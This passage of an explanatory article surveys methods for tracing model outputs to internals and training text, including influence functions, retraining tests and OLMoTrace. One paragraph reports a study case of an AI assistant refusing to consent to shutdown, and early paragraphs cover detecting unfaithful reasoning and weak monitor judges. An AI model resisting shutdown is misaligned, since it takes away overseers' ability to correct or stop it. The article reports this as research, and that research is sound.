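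A second experiment produced better internal evidence but worse monitoring. A model looked for security flaws in 59 pieces of code. One direction in its activations was associated with pointing out a flaw. Removing that direction changed 15 of the model's verdicts, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11. But three OpenAI models that judged the written analyses gave the right rating only 42% of the time, even though they had the correct answers. Always guessing the most common rating would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, all three accepted a claim that hidden null characters would cause a memory error, although the functions in question all stop at the same character.

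Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, compare the reasoning text with the model's internal computation. For each sentence of the reasoning, they trace a small circuit from a few important tokens. They then compare the relationships between circuits with the relationships between sentences, and treat a large mismatch as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful. This detected unfaithful reasoning better than earlier methods on four datasets. But it requires access to the model's activations, and the mismatch score doesn't show what actually caused the answer.

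## Tracing an answer to training text

Even a complete trace from prompt to answer would not show where a model learned that Paris is the capital of France, because the parameters contain no list of the documents that shaped them. Researchers instead either estimate how the model would differ if a document had been left out of training, or search the training data for text that matches the answer.

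### How training mixes documents together

In each training step, a model processes a batch of documents and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text. Each step changes a large share of the parameters, and the documents all affect the same set of parameters. The size and direction of each change also depend on earlier changes.

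A model with a single parameter θ is enough to show the result. Suppose each document contains one number x, the loss is ½(θ − x)², and each step moves θ halfway towards x. Starting from 0, a document with the number 2 moves θ to 1, and a document with the number 6 then moves it to 3.5. Without the first document, θ would have ended at 3, so the second step halved the first document's effect from 1 to 0.5. If the documents came in the opposite order, θ would end at 2.5. The final value of 3.5 is not enough to work out which numbers the documents contained.

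Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the rule for real networks. If rₜ is the rate at which the parameters at step t change as one document's weight in training is reduced, then

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + (η/B)gₜ

where η is the step size, B is the number of documents in a batch, and gₜ is the document's own gradient, which counts only when the document is in the batch. Hₜ is the curvature of the batch's loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the parameters change. The first term passes the document's earlier effect through each later step and alters it on the way. In the example, the curvature is 1 and the step size is ½, so the second document halves the first one's effect.

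### Retraining without a document

The ideal test is to train the model again without the document and compare the outputs:

influence of z = f(trained on everything) − f(trained on everything except z)

Here z is the document and f is the output of interest, such as the logit for "Paris". *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Testing every document would take 3.2 billion more training runs.

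Randomness makes the comparison even harder. Models start from random parameters and train on the documents in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Researchers have to average over many runs to separate a document's effect from this noise. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to check 50 documents, with GPT-2 small and 1,024 short training texts. An average can also miss part of the effect. In a small experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one example changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run.

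### One fact in 1,000 documents

Suppose 1,000 documents state that Paris is the capital of France, and each adds 0.01 to the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon", the only other candidate. Without any of them, "Lyon" would lead by 2.

| Documents removed | Lead of "Paris" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Paris |
| 1 | 7.99 | Paris |
| 500 | 3 | Paris |
| 900 | −1 | Lyon |
| All 1,000 | −2 | Lyon |

If 1,000 training documents together produced the answer "Paris", removing them one at a time will leave the answer unchanged and identify no source. Similarly, removing GPT-2 small's name mover heads can understate their role, because its backup heads compensate for the loss.

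Because training is random, a single document's effect is hard to detect even when a researcher measures the lead instead of the answer. If retraining on the same documents typically shifts the lead by 0.3, measuring a difference of 0.01 with an uncertainty of 0.005 would take about 7,200 runs with the document and 7,200 without it. Removing all 1,000 documents at once gives a clear result after a few runs, but the researcher must already know which documents belong to the group.

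Splitting the credit equally gives each document 0.01, which is accurate here. But as with credit shared between the inputs of OR, the equal shares don't show that any 201 of the documents would have been enough.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of a document from the finished model. They ask how the parameters would shift if the document counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the output:

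influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The calculation has three parts:

1. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on document z. Moving the parameters in the opposite direction makes the model predict the document better.
2. H is the Hessian, a table of the curvature of the average loss over all the training data. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movements that would quickly raise that loss and enlarges those that would hardly affect it.
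3. ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Multiplying it by the shift, number by number, and adding up the results gives the change in the output.

Dividing the result by the number of training documents gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of z. Reversing the sign gives the effect of removing one.

Suppose the model with one parameter has been trained on 1,000 numbers that average 4, so θ is 4. For an extra document with the number 6, the loss gradient is 4 − 6 = −2 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that θ will rise by 2/1,000, to 4.002. Retraining with the extra document would give 4,006/1,001, or about 4.001998. The estimate is this close because the loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it, neither of which is normally true of a language model.

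The Hessian is also far too big, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues still applied influence functions to models of up to that size, up from a previous record of 300 million parameters. They replaced the Hessian with a simpler matrix, calculated as if the network's output were a linear function of its parameters, and added a constant to the diagonal so that the matrix had an inverse. They then approximated this matrix with a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. They included only the MLPs' parameters and searched only a fraction of the training text.

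One test case was an AI assistant that refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the refusal, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science fiction story in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. This suggests that larger models draw on more abstract similarities. However, the models in the study were smaller than the one that wrote the refusal, and the analysis left out the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

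The small size of the estimated influences supports the view that many passages each contribute a little to an answer. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as likely. Values above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight answers that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a passage above 1. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples together. Influence was still uneven, with the top 1% of passages accounting for 12% to 52% of the positive total in a 22-billion-parameter model.

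Word order mattered too. Passages had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. "Paris is the capital of France" might therefore have little influence on how a model completes "The capital of France is", even though it states the same fact.

### Whether the estimates match retraining

Doubts about these estimates predate their use in large models. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared them with effects measured by retraining, both in image classifiers and in a tiny network that identifies iris flowers. For the tiny network, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 when training penalised large parameters and 0.51 when it did not. Making the network wider or deeper also lowered the correlation. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even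 the effects measured by retraining were noisy.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are accurate answers to another question. Retraining starts again from scratch, whereas an influence function describes a small adjustment to the finished network. They defined this adjustment as the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It reduces the weight of one example while penalising changes to the network's parameters and to its predictions on the training data. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with three ways of measuring the effect of removing an example, for networks that recognise handwritten digits:

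| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training of the finished network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network was tested with only 20 removed examples, so the individual figures in the first two columns are imprecise, but the contrast with the last column is large. The reply defends the calculation more than its usual interpretation. Whether a model would still output "Paris" if a certain page had been left out of its training data is a question about retraining. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF because retraining would have taken too much compute, and they left open how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

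A newer method, *MAGIC* (2025), computes what *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes as a gradient through the entire training procedure. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the output depends only on the weight of each document, and it predicts the effects of changing the data almost exactly. This is closer to what people want to know about a deployed model, which is the product of one particular run. However, *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the method's validity depends on how the model was trained, and that a quantity it carries back through every step grows too large for the computer to store over a full run.

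### Recent tests in language models

To test the estimates fairly, researchers need an answer whose source they know. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion parameters invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function. For a question about each fact, they then checked how many of the documents stating it ranked at the top. With one document per fact, EK-FAC found 70% of the documents, and TRAK, which compresses the gradients, found about 90%. With 50 documents per fact, EK-FAC found 45% and TRAK less than 10%.

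Part of the reason lies in how training measures loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds are −log(p / (1 − p)). In the 1,000-document example, a lead of 8 gives "Paris" a probability of 99.97%. If the model is equally confident when it reads those documents, the factor 1 − p is about 0.0003. The better a model has learned a fact, the less the gradient reflects the very words that taught it.

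Yu and colleagues therefore used the log-odds instead, and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens rather than all of them. In one test with 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100% for a simple method that compares gradients without a Hessian. The changes also helped on a separate set of facts. When the researchers removed the documents EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 46% instead of 30%. So some of the earlier failures came from fixable choices in the method, although 50 documents about an invented function are still easier to trace than thousands of web pages about Paris.

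Real facts are harder to isolate. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that supported the facts the first had learned. They removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and those that mentioned only one part if that part was fairly rare. On facts with at least ten supporting sentences, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model got some facts right that the first got wrong. For instance, with "Warsaw" gone from much of the text, it no longer competed strongly with "Prague" as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

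The researchers then looked at facts that only the first model knew. Of the ten sentences that K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, rated most influential, 66% mentioned just one part of the fact and 19% mentioned both. The single mentions may have ranked highly because of errors in the estimates. But a model may also learn from sentences about Paris alone that "Paris" is a likely answer to questions about capitals, in which case those sentences did contribute. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because it removed some of the single mentions too.

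Influence estimates can be useful for groups of training sentences even if no single sentence matters. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical patterns in small language models. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 others with the highest estimated influence, and retrained the model with the same starting parameters and data order. Accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 similar random sentences. For the five patterns with enough examples to compare, it also fell more than when they removed 60,000 sentences containing the pattern.

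### Searching for matching text

Text matching avoids gradients altogether. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. This requires access to the data, which many companies keep private. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens:

1. Before any search, the software sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary.
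2. For each position in the answer, it looks up where the rest of the answer would belong in that order. The longest match must begin at one of the two neighbouring entries, so a single lookup is enough.
3. It discards matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps those made up of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

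This took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. In one case, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words, so a user could open them to check the claim. In another, the model solved a competition problem, and its calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten appeared word for word in the training data.

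Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as a cause of the output. The model may have copied the calculation, or it may have learned the formula from other examples and calculated 210 itself. A document can also influence an answer without sharing a phrase with it, as the story about the ship's computer apparently did. If 1,000 documents contain the same sentence about Paris, OLMoTrace shows ten of them at random, and there is no reason to think those ten influenced the answer more than the other 990.

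Small edits can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, and for passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first. Other systems search for similar meaning instead of identical words, but similarity doesn't show that a text caused the output either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* states this limitation of its own search tool, which ranks training texts by how similarly the model represents them.

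Shared words are a better guide to the cause in some cases than in others. In the tests with invented facts, BM25 did well throughout, because the name of a made-up function appears in few documents besides those that define it. In the grammar experiment, Dai and colleagues also removed the 60,000 sentences that BM25 rated most similar to the test sentences, which did less damage than removing those selected using influence functions.
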